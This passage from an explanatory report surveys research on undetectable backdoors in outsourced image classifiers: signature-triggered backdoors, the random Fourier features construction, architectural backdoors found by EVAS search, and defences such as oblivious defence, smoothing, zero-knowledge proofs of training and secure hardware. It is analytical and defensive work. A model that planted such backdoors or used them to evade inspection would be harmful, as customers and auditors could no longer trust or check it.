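2. The trainer builds a signature checker, which contains the public key, into the model alongside the classifier.
3. The checker reads one part of each input as a message, one bit as a requested answer, and another part as a signature on both.
4. If the signature is valid, the model gives the requested answer. Otherwise it gives the honest classifier's answer.

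In a photograph, the signature could occupy the lowest bits of some colour values. A 2,048-bit signature and the bit for the answer would change at most 2,049 of the 150,528 values, by one step each, which is too small a change for anyone to see.

An ordinary photograph has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the backdoored model is as accurate as the honest one. To find any input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. Seeing other altered photographs would not help the tester make a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

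This backdoor has practical weaknesses. Recompressing or resizing a photograph would destroy a signature in the lowest bits, although the trainer could make the signature sturdier with error-correcting codes. A customer who exports the model might also find the checker, because the general construction doesn't hide it.

### When inspecting the weights does not help

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for a training method called random Fourier features. The method produces a network with one hidden layer. It draws that layer's weights gᵢ and shifts bᵢ at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output weights wᵢ:

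h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

A dishonest trainer can follow this method exactly and tamper only with the random numbers. The trainer draws the gᵢ so that, for some secret vector k, every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by about half a period:

cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ + ½)) = −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the model gives the opposite answer. No efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as does much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

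The result has limits. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k and then use the backdoor on any input. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof covers only single-layer networks with random weights, and that the 2022 work included no test on a real architecture. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without k can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the backdoor's, so k gives its owner little extra power.

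Bogdanov and colleagues overcame some of these limits with a backdoor for deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. Someone who holds the backdoor's secret can find very different inputs that the network maps to almost identical outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently.

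Even unlimited computing power would not reliably reveal this backdoor, because honestly trained and backdoored networks have almost the same probability distribution. If the first layer compresses n input values to m, the distance between the two distributions is roughly √(m/n). For a photograph with 150,528 values compressed to 1,500, the distance would be about 0.1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The best possible test would then be right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

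Most image services probably do not train networks of this form, but research is moving towards the ones they do use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend the approach to modern image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, these papers offer weager guarantees than their own work, and the second paper's guarantees rest on experiments. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reproduced the core of the 2022 construction in ordinary Python, which suggests that the attack does not require rare skills.

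### What follows for certifying robustness

Suppose a provider had a training method that produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If the provider were dishonest, it could add the signature backdoor to one of these classifiers. Practically every input would then have an adversarial example, but no efficient test through the endpoint could distinguish the backdoored classifier from the original.

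A robustness score measured through an endpoint therefore applies only to attackers who lack the key. In the worked example, the marketplace measured a robust accuracy of 38 per cent on weapons. If its provider had planted a backdoor, the test would still give 38 per cent, even though robust accuracy could be zero against a seller who bought altered photographs from the key's owner.

When an inspector has the model's weights, researchers have proved that detecting a backdoor is impossible only for particular kinds of network. An inspector may find a backdoor in an ordinary exported model, but failing to find one does not prove the model is clean.

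### Backdoors in the architecture

A backdoor can also lie in a network's structure, where replacing the weights does not remove it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested this by erasing the weights of VGG-11 networks with different backdoors and retraining the networks on clean photographs of faces. This completely removed the BadNets backdoor, which was in the weights, but the architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing whenever the trigger was present.

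The researchers designed that architecture by hand. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* describes an attack that instead uses an automated search called EVAS. The attacker publishes an architecture, and the victim trains it on clean data. A separate network then generates a different trigger for each image. The table shows how often the triggers produced the attacker's chosen label on CIFAR-10, before and after retraining each network from new random weights.

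| Architecture | First training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Found by EVAS | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 59.7% | 31.2% |
| Random architecture 1 | 53.2% | 39.7% |
| Random architecture 2 | 47.0% | 45.0% |

EVAS made the attack more effective, but the attack also worked fairly often on networks that nobody had tampered with. On CIFAR-100, the attack's success rate after retraining was only five points higher on the EVAS network than on ResNet-18. The result looks more like a deliberate choice of an unusually weak architecture than a secret backdoor. The attack doesn't depend on a secret key, so an outsider who trained a copy of the network could probably build a trigger generator too.

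*Neural Architectural Backdoors* reports that two standard detectors missed the EVAS backdoor. One of them looks for a single trigger that works on every image, so its failure is unsurprising. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that automated search can also make malicious structures harder to spot because it produces such complex networks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

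*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its defence to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The paper illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong for 15 per cent of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 0.85³, or 61 per cent, of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if an attacker has corrupted the program's direct answer for x + y.

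The same idea provably removes a model's backdoors if the true labels are close to a simple function of the input, such as a linear function or a shallow decision tree. It needs only queries to the model and no assumptions about the model that the customer cannot check. But the work is theoretical and has not been demonstrated on a large model, and whether a photograph shows a knife is almost certainly not such a simple function of its pixels. Where the condition holds, a customer could often train a simple model without a service.

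Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, works with a model of any size but needs about 100 queries per photograph. The signature described above has a Euclidean size of √2,049/255, or 0.18, so smoothing with a certified radius of 0.32 would stop it. But a trainer who expects smoothing can design the signature to make a larger change. The trainer can also make the model wrong everywhere around a chosen photograph, so that the noisy copies all get the same wrong answer.

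Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a trainer can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent. A customer who tried to fine-tune it would notice that it had not changed. Retraining from scratch removes backdoors stored in the weights, but the customer has to pay for the whole training run and find someone else to do it. The experiments on this used small image networks.

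### Checking how the provider trained the model

A customer could demand evidence of how the provider trained the model instead of examining the finished model. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for every step of low-rank fine-tuning. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 200 steps that normally takes less than a minute could therefore need 14 hours of proving.

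*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving takes 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a laptop can check the final proof in less than 0.2 seconds. Proving full training is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11. Its own method avoids this delay by proving only how well a fixed model scores on data that an auditor chooses after the model is fixed. This stops a provider from swapping models or preparing for the test, but it cannot reveal a backdoor that the test would miss.

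An auditor can also repeat the training and compare the results. Different processors round numbers differently, so the two runs can produce different weights even if the trainer is honest. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) solved this by calculating at higher precision and recording how the trainer rounded certain values. If the runs still differ, a binary search finds the first step where they diverge, which takes about 14 comparisons for 10,000 saved steps.

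Secure hardware takes much less computation than proofs. It encrypts the memory in use, keeps the operator from altering the calculation, and signs a record of the software it loaded. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent when training on eight processors. They work for a confidential-computing company and did not test whether the protection holds. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) of ETH Zurich found a performance loss of 4 to 8 per cent on an older processor, but they measured only running models, not training them. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one processor.

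| Method | What it shows | Cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of full training | Every step followed the agreed method | About 15 minutes per step | VGG-11 |
| Proof of low-rank fine-tuning | Every step followed the agreed method | 122–249 seconds per step | 13 billion parameters |
| Proof of a test score | The fixed model earned the score | 131 seconds for the main operations | 13 billion parameters |
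| Repeated training | Where two runs differ | A second training run | 117 million parameters |
| Secure hardware | Which software ran, unaltered | 10–13% more training time | About 43 billion parameters |

All the checks on training can miss the random-features backdoor if they do not cover the random numbers, because this backdoor follows the agreed method exactly and tampers only with those numbers. The customer can supply the numbers, or the two sides can generate them jointly. It is harder to settle who decides the agreed method. On an automatic service, the provider chooses the architecture and the backbone, so even a perfect proof could show only that the provider faithfully fine-tuned a network that already had a backdoor.

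Customers also cannot introduce these checks on their own. In their review of hosted language models, Zhou and colleagues found that every cryptographic or hardware protection against a provider needs that provider's cooperation.

### No reported case in a commercial training service

None of these studies reports a backdoor in a model from a commercial training service. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because tests would not detect the best backdoors. Providers also have a strong commercial reason not to plant them, but a backdoor could still come from a rogue employee or a compromised backbone.

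Gu and colleagues found that tampering with public models could go unnoticed. In the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of pretrained networks, 22 listings had no checksum, the short code that lets users verify a download. One model's file did not match its checksum, and nobody mentioned this in the model's 24 comments.
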